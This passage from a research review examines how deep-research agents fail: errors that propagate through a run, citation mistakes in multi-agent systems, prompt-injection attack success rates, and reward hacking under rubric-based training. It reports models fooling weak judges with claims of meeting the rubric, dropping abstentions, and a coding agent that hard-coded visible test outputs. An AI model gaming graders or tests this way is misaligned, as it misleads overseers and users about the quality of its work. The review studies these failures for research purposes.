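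The altered questions tested whether agents would report that no answer existed. Gemini never did, and OpenAI's agent did so for 28% of them. Qwen and Salesforce did so for 72% and 80%, but neither correctly answered any of the 25 short questions that had answers. Their high scores may therefore reflect a tendency to give no answer more than an ability to detect missing evidence.

### Whether early mistakes spread

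Zhan and colleagues describe a "domino effect", in which early errors cause later ones. They linked two errors if the earlier false claim implied the later one or if the agent acted on the earlier claim. They could link errors this way for only three agents. In runs by OpenAI's agent and Gemini, more than 57% of the errors that led to others came in the first third of the run. Salesforce's agent made more of its errors late.

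The 57% is close to what chance alone would produce, because an error has to come before the errors it causes. If two linked errors fell at random moments in a run, the earlier one would fall in the first third with probability 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9, or about 56%. The timing therefore doesn't show that early errors are especially likely to spread. Fewer than 2% of the agents' steps built on an earlier false claim (last column of the table), although this figure leaves out false claims that led only to more false claims.

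Other studies give the idea some support. Among the runs Wang and colleagues examined, failed runs had more first errors near the beginning and near the end than successful ones. *IterSynth* reports that once a wrong claim had entered the agent's running summary, the agent tended to search for support for it instead of contrary evidence. That observation comes from reading a sample of failed runs, with no count of how often it happened.

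A related worry is that agents rely too much on what they find first, which Zhan and colleagues call the "Anchor Effect". Agents used much less of what they retrieved late in a run, even when it was more relevant to the question. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with the stronger GPT-5 in Salesforce's agent, the share of used material that came from the early stage hardly changed (38.9% and 39.4%). This suggests that the agent's design contributes to the pattern. But 39% is not far above one third, and an agent may reasonably use less of a late page if it repeats earlier ones.

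By contrast, when Zhu and colleagues planted false documents in the material that agents could find, the documents misled agents more often the later they appeared. On average, 40.5% of reports endorsed the false conclusion when the document was there before research began, and 44.2% when it appeared during the research. The rate rose sharply when the agent saw the document just before writing. This is probably because the agent has time to find contrary evidence after an early document, but not after a late one. If agents simply trusted whatever they read first, the earliest documents should have misled them most often.

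Both effects could be real, since an agent might neglect most of what it finds late in a run and still be misled by one prominent document. But the evidence doesn't justify treating the start of a run as the only dangerous part.

### Which agent introduced the error

In a system with several agents, Hirsch and colleagues trace an unsupported sentence backwards:

1. A judge model finds a sentence in the final report that needs a citation but has none that supports it.
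2. It compares the sentence with the material that the orchestrator received. If the material doesn't support the sentence, the orchestrator hallucinated it. If the material does support it, the judge checks whether the orchestrator relied on an uncited statement, left off the citation or gave only some of the citations needed.
3. If the orchestrator made none of these mistakes, the judge moves back to the agent that supplied the material and repeats the test. It stops when it finds a mistake or reaches an original web page.

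In the asthma report, suppose a researcher agent's note gives the 12% fall with a link to the hospital's annual report, and the orchestrator repeats the figure without the link. The tracing attributes a citation mistake to the orchestrator. If the researcher agent invented the figure in its note and the orchestrator copied it with its link, the tracing attributes a hallucination to the researcher agent.

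They tested the three open systems that ranked highest on DeepResearch Bench in May 2026, using 20 of its tasks.

| System | Citation recall | Report errors traced to the orchestrator | Report errors that were hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

The remaining errors were citation mistakes. In MS-Agent, the other 47.4% of errors came from a separate agent that drafts the report before the orchestrator edits it. Some of MS-Agent's final citations pointed to its own internal notes, which a reader can't open. TrajectoryKit uses one small model throughout, and its orchestrator often attached invented statistics to real sources. The researchers suspect that the strength of the model matters more than how the agents are organised, but they didn't test this by changing only the model.

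When each agent's sentences were tested separately, AI-Q's researcher agents made mistakes in 70.8% of theirs and its orchestrator in 30.9%. Yet only 14.8% of the errors in the final reports were traced to the researcher agents.

One reason is that many of the researcher agents' sentences never reached the report. Another is that the tracing works backward from the end and stops at the first mistake it finds. If a researcher agent invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the error is attributed only to the orchestrator. The orchestrator therefore contributed a mistake of its own to 84.7% of the errors, but some of those sentences may have gone wrong earlier.

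The results still suggested two simple changes to AI-Q, which Hirsch and colleagues tested separately on 50 tasks:

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Orchestrator gets extracts from pages instead of researchers' notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| Orchestrator told not to use uncited information | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

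Both changes raised recall by about 5 points with little or no effect on the quality score. The extracts probably helped because each came from a single page, and only 3.8% of AI-Q's extracts had lost important context. The standard error of each recall figure is 3 to 4 points, so chance could explain some of the gain. After either change, about 30% of the claims that needed support still lacked it.

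### How far the counts agree

In the OPPO team's December 2025 taxonomy, 28% of failures fall under reasoning, 33% under retrieval and 39% under generation. The most common types are fabricated content (19%) and gathering too little outside information (16%). Misunderstanding the request accounts for 11%.

At a 2026 ICML workshop, Yu and colleagues presented a taxonomy that separates agents that look for short answers from agents that write reports. For reports, they tested two systems on the 100 tasks in DeepResearch Bench. A run could have more than one failure.

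| Runs out of 100 | Open Deep Research, with GPT-5 | Step-DeepResearch, with Step-3.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported content in the report | 25 | 80 |
| Drifted from the request | 51 | 7 |
| Ignored conflicts or relied too heavily on some sources | 10 | 23 |
| None of these | 44 | 13 |

All four studies that cover reports found a substantial amount of unsupported content. Beyond that, it is difficult to compare their figures, because they count different things:

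| Study | What the percentage is a share of | Unsupported or invented content |
|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | Claims made during a run | 10–15% |
| OPPO team | All failures found in the reports | 19% |
| Yu and colleagues | Runs with at least one such failure | 25% and 80% |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Report sentences without proper citation support | 11%, 31% and 95% |

These figures could all be right at once, since a low rate per claim is compatible with a high rate per run.

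The categories also have different boundaries. Yu and colleagues count ignoring the format the user asked for as drifting from the request, while the OPPO team can count it as a fault in generation. The OPPO team puts a failure to check sources under retrieval, even though it may show only in the writing. The 51 runs that drifted therefore don't contradict the OPPO team's 11% for misunderstanding the request.

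The same mistake can count as a failure of searching or of writing. Suppose the agent finds no admissions data for the official's city and invents the 12%. A researcher who looks for the first thing that went wrong would blame the search, while one who looks for the first false statement would blame the writing.

### Thin evidence or bad writing-up

For hard questions with short answers, too little evidence is the bigger problem. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) assigns each failed run to the earliest stage at which the agent could no longer recover. On BrowseComp, about 78% of failures began with a poor choice of search direction. On GAIA, about 6% did, and more failures began when the agent combined what it had found.

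Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern on BrowseComp. Of 100 runs with GPT-5-mini, 41 failed because of poor queries, 20 because the agent relied on search extracts without opening the pages, and 20 because it stopped too soon, a shortcut that outcome rewards can reinforce. On xbench-DeepSearch, GPT-5-mini stopped too soon in 75 of 100 runs, compared with 1 for MiroThinker, an open model trained for research. The mix of errors therefore depends on the model as well as the task.

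Technical faults in tool use seem to matter less. On GAIA, 72% of MiroThinker's steps had such a fault, such as using the wrong search tool or reaching a page that wouldn't load, but it still answered 63% of the questions correctly. On BrowseComp, only 25% of its steps had a technical fault, and it answered 17% of the questions correctly.

In reports, more of the recorded errors appear during writing than during searching. The OPPO team counted more failures in generation than in retrieval, and Hirsch and colleagues traced most of AI-Q's citation errors to the orchestrator. About 48% of the orchestrator's errors were sentences it left uncited even though it had received a source for them, so more searching would not have fixed them.

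Poor writing-up probably causes more of the citation errors in reports than poor retrieval does, but nobody has separated the causes well enough to say which is responsible for more of the false claims. Agents often fabricate to cover a gap in the evidence, and the OPPO team found that fabrication tended to occur in the same reports as too little searching. If thin evidence caused just 15% of the fabrications, counting those cases as retrieval errors instead of generation errors would make the two categories equal.

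### Errors that come from the pages

An agent can also go wrong because a page is unreliable. *DRNOISE* (2026) found that agents often accept a fluent, direct answer from a summary or news article without checking the underlying records. For the asthma question, an agent might copy the 12% from a press release even though the hospital's monthly figures, a few clicks away, show a smaller fall.

A page can also contain instructions aimed at the agent. The table shows how often each type of attack succeeded in OpenAI's prompt injection tests, before and after OpenAI added safeguards.

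| What the attack tried to make the agent do | Text, before | Text, after | With images, before | With images, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with a phrase such as "hacked" | 4.0% | 0% | 9.4% | 0% |
| Answer with a phrase such as "access granted" | 3.1% | 0% | 10.7% | 0% |
| Put a random location in the answer | 3.5% | 0.5% | 18.5% | 2.6% |
| Recommend or advertise a website | 3.1% | 0% | 5.4% | 0% |
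| Do an irrelevant translation | 1.5% | 0% | 13.5% | 0% |

Each of the two nonzero figures in the "after" columns represents one successful attack. But the tests were small, so the true rate could still be as high as 1.5% where none of about 200 attempts succeeded, and about 8% where none of 35 did.

One safeguard was to train the agent on examples of these attacks. Such training isn't designed to catch ordinary false claims. The documents that Zhu and colleagues planted contained a false conclusion and apparent evidence for it, but no instructions.

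## Whether more optimisation produces more reward hacking

Training should reduce an agent's ordinary mistakes, such as misreading a table. It could also make the agent better at producing faults that the grader misses. The argument that heavier training leads to more reward hacking has three premises:

1. The reward leaves out part of what readers want. A rubric might reward the asthma report for mentioning a smoking ban without checking whether the conclusion takes the ban into account.
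2. The longer training continues, the more the agent exploits these omissions. Careful research and shortcuts may both raise the reward at first, but once the agent has made the easy improvements, shortcuts may be the cheapest way to gain more.
3. Longer runs give an agent more places to take shortcuts, and graders find them harder to check.

The first premise is hard to dispute, because no existing reward covers everything a health official needs. The second is less certain, because training can go on for a long time without doing harm if better research is easier to learn than the shortcuts.

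Over-optimisation is training past the point where true quality starts to fall while the proxy reward keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in 2022 for learned reward models, which are trained to predict how good an answer is. According to *Rubric Dropout*, they found that a separate measure of quality rose and then fell as optimisation continued.

"More optimisation" can mean three things for a research agent. Trainers can run more training steps, so the reward changes the model more times. They can allow longer runs during training, so a single reward covers more searches and pages. Or a user can let the finished agent search for longer, which doesn't change the model. Most of the careful experiments are about training steps.

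### More training with a weak judge and a strong one

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, May 2026) provides the most detailed measurements. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, to answer medical and scientific questions, with a rubric for each question. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and weak model, in some runs and the much more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in others.

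These models wrote each answer without searching, so the experiments can't show what happens to an agent's searches or citations. But they do test the kind of reward that trainers use for reports.

A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but its verdicts were not used in training. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of each.

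Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the training judge had just begun to give credit. They calculated:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose an answer about low-emission zones newly gets credit for three criteria, with weights of 3, 2 and 1. If all three models on the panel reject the criterion with a weight of 2, the exploitation rate is 2 ÷ 6, or 33%. A criterion that only two models reject doesn't count as exploited, so the measure is conservative.

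| Subject | Weak judge, start of training | Weak judge, end of training | Strong judge, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

By the end of training with the weak judge, the model was mostly learning to get credit it didn't deserve, while with the strong judge the rate showed no upward trend. The medical result with the weak judge also held for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, where the rate again began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

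The exploitation rate can rise without the answers getting worse, because when a model runs out of real improvements, undeserved credits make up a larger share of the new credits even if their number stays the same. But the other measurements also suggest over-optimisation. The weak judge's scores kept climbing after the panel's had levelled off. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, though it still scored higher than the untrained model. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end of training.

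Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 undeserved credits by cause. In 36%, the answer met only part of a criterion, for example by comparing two cities without explaining the difference when the criterion required both. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something that the answer only implied or left out. In the other 29%, the judge accepted something on roughly the right subject, such as a passage on air quality when the criterion was about hospital admissions. The weak judge gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both. They also barely changed during training, as the model exploited the same few weaknesses more and more often.

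Trainers can't easily see this in their own figures, because the weak judge's reward was highest at or near the end of every run. The researchers found a warning sign that is cheaper than using a panel of models. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it would have been to write those answers without the rubric. In every run, this likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

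### A good judge with an incomplete rubric

A strong judge can apply only the criteria in its rubric, so the researchers tested whether the rubrics were adequate. They showed the panel of three models pairs of medical answers, one from the untrained model and one from the model trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when it did not.

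| Quality, on a scale from 1 to 7 | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

The rubrics may explain much of this. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted material. During training, the model went from meeting 27.6% of the first kind of criterion to 42.5%, while its score on the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers became longer and made more claims, including more false ones. The researchers note that this is a correlation. But DRACO, Perplexity's benchmark for reports, has almost the same imbalance, so agents trained on similar rubrics would have a similar incentive.

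Graders without a rubric may penalise long answers, even though someone who orders a research report expects length. That could explain the fall in conciseness, but not so easily the fall in factual correctness. By this measure too, the overall decline was smaller with the strong judge than with the weak one: about 1 point rather than 2.3 in medicine, and 0.31 rather than 1.65 in science. The researchers could afford only one training run per setting, and models did all of this grading.

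*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) found a larger reversal. It trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions with rubrics and tested it on HealthBench for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria written for each case, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0.

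After training, the model wrote four times as much. When told "My baby has a fever", it produced nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in a long text. These models didn't browse either, and a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rather than clinicians, graded the answers.

The study attributes the problem to the usual practice of adding up the marks, which lets a model that misses the most important point make up the loss with easy ones. The researchers found this incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases. Naming one more relevant item, without analysing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

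They then grouped the criteria so that a group earned credit only if the answer met every criterion in it. With the wording of the criteria unchanged, appropriateness after training was 34.9 instead of 26.0. Their full method also rewrites each group and adds a condition that cancels the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. Appropriateness then reached 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1. Making the answers 42% shorter while keeping the original summed reward hardly helped, so length alone didn't cause the drop.

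DR Tulu's rubric reward is also a weighted sum, so an agent writing the asthma report could make the same trade. It could lose marks for not saying that the smoking ban might explain the fall in admissions, and make them up by listing more cities, pollutants and policies.

The amount of harm depends on the task. Appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. On ResearchQA, where good answers to the academic questions are broad, the ordinary summed reward raised the score by 11 points and beat the grouped version. A research report needs both breadth and a sound conclusion, so neither the medical result nor the ResearchQA result is enough to predict the effect on reports.

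In a repeat of the medical training, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps and then to 23.8 by step 300. More training did make the answers less appropriate, but most of the decline came too early to fit a simple picture of gradual over-optimisation, and stopping at step 50 would not have prevented it.

### Changing which criteria count

Trainers can try to stop a model from exploiting the same criteria at every step by varying which criteria they use. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random 30% or 50% of each rubric at every training step, but always keeps at least three criteria. The judge scores all answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. For example, a model might learn to open every answer with a tidy summary because the judge then marks it as well organised. With dropout, the summary earns no credit for organisation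 when that criterion is left out.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they also used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, to grade answers on a different benchmark. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model. "Late" is the average score from step 400 to step 600.

| Criteria left out | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
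|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Without dropout, the medical score peaked around step 240 and then declined, even though the training judge's score for the same answers kept rising, to 72%. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found the same pattern with learned reward models. Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the model lost 16.4 points between its peak and step 600 with half the criteria left out, compared with 21.5 points with all of them.

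Peak scores were nearly the same with and without dropout, so stopping at the right time would have helped more than dropout did. In science, the model trained without dropout peaked at 67.5, about 10 points above the best dropout run's average late in training. But knowing when to stop requires a trustworthy judge. Here the stronger judge cost 20 times as much as the training judge, and it only had to read single answers, not hundreds of web pages.

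Giving more weight to the criteria on which the answers differed most had the opposite effect. In medicine, it lowered the score late in training to 27.0, below the score from ordinary training. DR Tulu similarly keeps the added criteria whose marks vary most, but it also continually replaces them, which may protect it. A single run with a different model is not enough to show that DR Tulu's rule is harmful.

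### Why there is no fixed danger point

The number of steps before hacking begins varies widely. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted four known biases in a judge, so that it gave a bonus for certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular format. They tested each bias on two sets of tasks. Hacking appeared in six of the eight settings, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478.

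The model found a bias sooner when the rewarded habit already tended to occur in good answers. Well-supported reports usually contain many links, so if the same pattern holds for research agents, they may learn early to add links whether or not the linked pages support the claims.

The model's earlier training matters too. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of preparing a model for rubric-based training in science. In the first, the model imitated finished answers by a stronger model that had seen the rubric. In the second, it wrote its own answers while the stronger model guided its choice of each word. Both versions then went through reinforcement learning with the same judge.

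After 600 training steps with the same judge, the first version had learned to fool the judge far more than the second. A keyword search flagged 75.2% of the first version's answers for claims that they were correct or met the rubric, compared with 1.7% of the second's. One answer got full marks although it only described the derivation it was supposed to contain and stated that it met the criteria. When the researchers told the judge to ignore such claims and regraded the flagged answers, the first version's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the second's fell only from 0.894 to 0.889.

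### What happens to agents that search

Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *EchoSpec*, provide the clearest measurements of search agents over the course of training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter agent to answer questions by searching a copy of Wikipedia, and rewarded it only when its answer exactly matched the known one. To test it, they asked it questions after deleting the evidence for the answers, and told it that it could abstain. Before training, it abstained on 47% of these questions. Within 100 training steps, this fell to between 3% and 14% in three separate runs.

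Counting abstentions doesn't require a judge model, so a biased grader can't explain the change. The reward can. As on BrowseComp, a wrong answer cost no more than admitting ignorance. Suppose instead that a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs λ. If the agent has a probability p of being right, then on average a guess earns:

p − (1 − p) × λ

This is positive only if p is above λ ÷ (1 + λ). The threshold is zero with no penalty and 50% with a penalty of 1, as on AA-Omniscience.

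Adding a penalty for wrong answers isn't enough, because standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which can cancel out the penalty's size. If two of eight runs on a question abstain and the other six give wrong answers, the abstentions get an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong answers −0.58, whether the penalty is 0.1 or 10. With this division and a penalty of 0.1, the agent soon abstained on 61% to 79% of questions it could have answered. Yang and colleagues therefore removed the division so that the size of the penalty still mattered.

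The agent's willingness to abstain collapsed within 100 steps, so this result does not show that agents get steadily worse with heavier training.

*Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (2025) provides partial evidence to the contrary. Reinforcement learning made search agents' reasoning less grounded in the evidence, but also made the agents more selective about when to give a final answer. The trained agents were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence and 8.4% when they had none.

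Results on evidence are also mixed. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents*, compared a 3-billion-parameter search agent before and after outcome-only training. The agent became more accurate on all seven tests, but the share of its correct answers that appeared in the retrieved text fell from 84.0% to 42.9% on Bamboogle and from 88.3% to 71.8% on MuSiQue. The drop on Bamboogle suggests that the agent was answering more from memory.

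Those two tests were not typical of the seven, which averaged 75.0% before training and 76.9% afterwards. The 84.0% for Bamboogle is also unreliable because it is based on few answers. The untrained agent gave an exactly correct answer to only 12% of the questions.

Liu and colleagues then changed how training credits the parts of a run. If an agent found the answer but misread it, their method penalised the search a little less and the final answer a little more, changing the credit for any one word by at most 10%. The average share of correct answers with evidence rose to 93.4%, and exact-match accuracy was 5.7 points higher than with ordinary training. The 93.4% may overstate the method's success, because the method and the evaluation both check whether the retrieved text contains the answer. Exact-match accuracy is measured without that check, so this concern doesn't apply to the 5.7-point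 gain.

Agents that browse can also hack simple parts of a reward. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) trained a medical search agent with a small bonus for correct formatting. The formatting score rose steadily, while accuracy fluctuated without improving. When the agent received the bonus only for correct answers, both improved.

Better rewards have improved citations in two browsing systems. The agent that Zhang and colleagues trained with a citation-aware reward supported more facts, whereas outcome-only training had reduced the number of supported facts. DR Tulu's citation precision and recall both rose, even though its citation reward could have taught it to copy sentences. Its report scores were still improving late in a run of 4,000 steps, much longer than any of the runs in which the medical models got worse. Other models graded those reports, so the gains don't prove that the reports became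 more accurate, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that long training always backfires.

One study of research agents, *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026), does report over-optimisation. According to the paper, when the agent was trained on much more data, it found blind spots in its evaluator and its factual accuracy declined. This supports the second premise more directly than the medical experiments do, but it concerns one training method, in which the evaluator is part of the system being trained.

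### Longer runs during training

There is much less evidence about the length of runs. One reason to expect trouble from longer runs is that a single reward covers more steps. Liu and colleagues examined training that rewarded only the final outcome. Between 38% and 51% of the search text leading up to the first page with the answer came from runs that ended in a wrong answer, so training discouraged that text. Those agents could take at most five turns. In a run with hundreds of steps, the link between a good search and the reward could be weaker still, though the study didn't test this.

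Rewarding agents for searching longer creates another opportunity for reward hacking, because an agent can earn the reward by making pointless searches. *LexiHorizon* (2026) therefore gives a bonus for effort only when the answer earns some credit, and limits the size of the bonus. These restrictions are a precaution against an expected problem and do not show how common it is.

Longer runs can also be a good sign. The agents that Zhang and colleagues trained with the citation-aware reward apparently searched more to support more of the facts in each question. Length alone is therefore not enough to tell whether an agent is being thorough or padding its run.

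### Longer work by coding agents

The best evidence on long tasks comes from programming. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a small program that reads data files to an entire operating system kernel. The agents could see and repeatedly run tests of single features, but hidden tests combined those features, as real use would. For each program, *SpecBench* measured the gap between the share of visible tests passed and the share of hidden tests passed.

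The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many programs failed the hidden ones, especially on large tasks. Among tasks whose reference solution was under 10,000 lines, the largest gap between visible and hidden pass rates was 21 percentage points. Among those above 25,000 lines, it was 100 points. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of attempts exceeded, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so some large tasks went well and some small ones went badly.

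More attempts did not reliably close the gap between visible and hidden test scores, and the worst cases often got worse. In one task, an agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. It first wrote a real one, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later it produced a 2,900-line table of the visible tests' expected outputs, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The software around the agent kept the table because it had the higher visible score.

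Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which is too broad because the hidden tests are harder, and an agent can fail them just because it isn't good enough. Stronger models did have smaller gaps. Deliberate cheating like the table was rare. More often, an agent had built each feature separately, and the features didn't work together.

Reports can have the same fault. An asthma report could mention the smoking ban in one section, give the length of each study in another, and still conclude that the low-emission zone caused the fall in admissions. It would meet criteria that require it to mention each point, but its conclusion would ignore both. Criteria for how the points fit together might help, but in programming, adding tests of combined features cut the gap on a database task from 35 points to 9 and widened it by 25 points on the compiler task.

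The rate of 27 points per tenfold increase does not apply to reports. The experiment involved no training, and the agents could check their visible score as they worked. A deep research agent usually can't see its grader while it answers a user's question. The compiler example is most relevant to systems that write several drafts and use a judge model to choose one, since the judge might choose the draft that best exploits the judge's weaknesses.

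### More searching by a finished agent

Onweller and colleagues tested more searching directly. They took two finished models, limited the number of tool calls per report to between 2 and 150, and checked the citations as in their main test:

| Maximum tool calls | Claims supported, GPT-5.4 | Claims supported, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
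| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The share of supported claims fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. At every limit, more than 92% of links still worked and more than 92% of pages were on topic.

The researchers think the models had too much material to keep track of. That would make longer runs less trustworthy, but it wouldn't be reward hacking, because the models' training was the same at every limit. Their program treats uncited sentences strictly, which may also have exaggerated the decline if longer searches led to longer passages. They don't say how many claims they checked at each limit, and the percentages for two tool calls could come from as few as 14 claims for GPT-5.4 and 5 for Claude.

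On BrowseComp, more searching makes agents more accurate, and leaked answers seem to explain little of that gain. Both results could hold for the same agent, because a BrowseComp question needs one correct answer, while an agent writing a report may have to match 60 claims to the right pages.

We found no study of agents writing reports from the live web that has independent graders check the claims against the cited pages and clearly isolates the effect of more training, or of longer runs during training. Researchers could do this by saving copies of one agent at several points in its training, giving each copy the same questions and search limits, and not telling the graders which copy wrote which report. They would need to repeat the training with different run lengths to separate the two effects.

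Such a test could also include questions for which the best possible evidence is known to be weak. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) uses this idea for short answers, which it grades from 1 to 7 by how well separate sources support them. If all the sources trace back to one original, no honest answer can score above 3. A higher score means the judge made a mistake or the agent has learned to present copies as independent confirmation. In the asthma report, ten news articles about the same hospital press release would count as one source.
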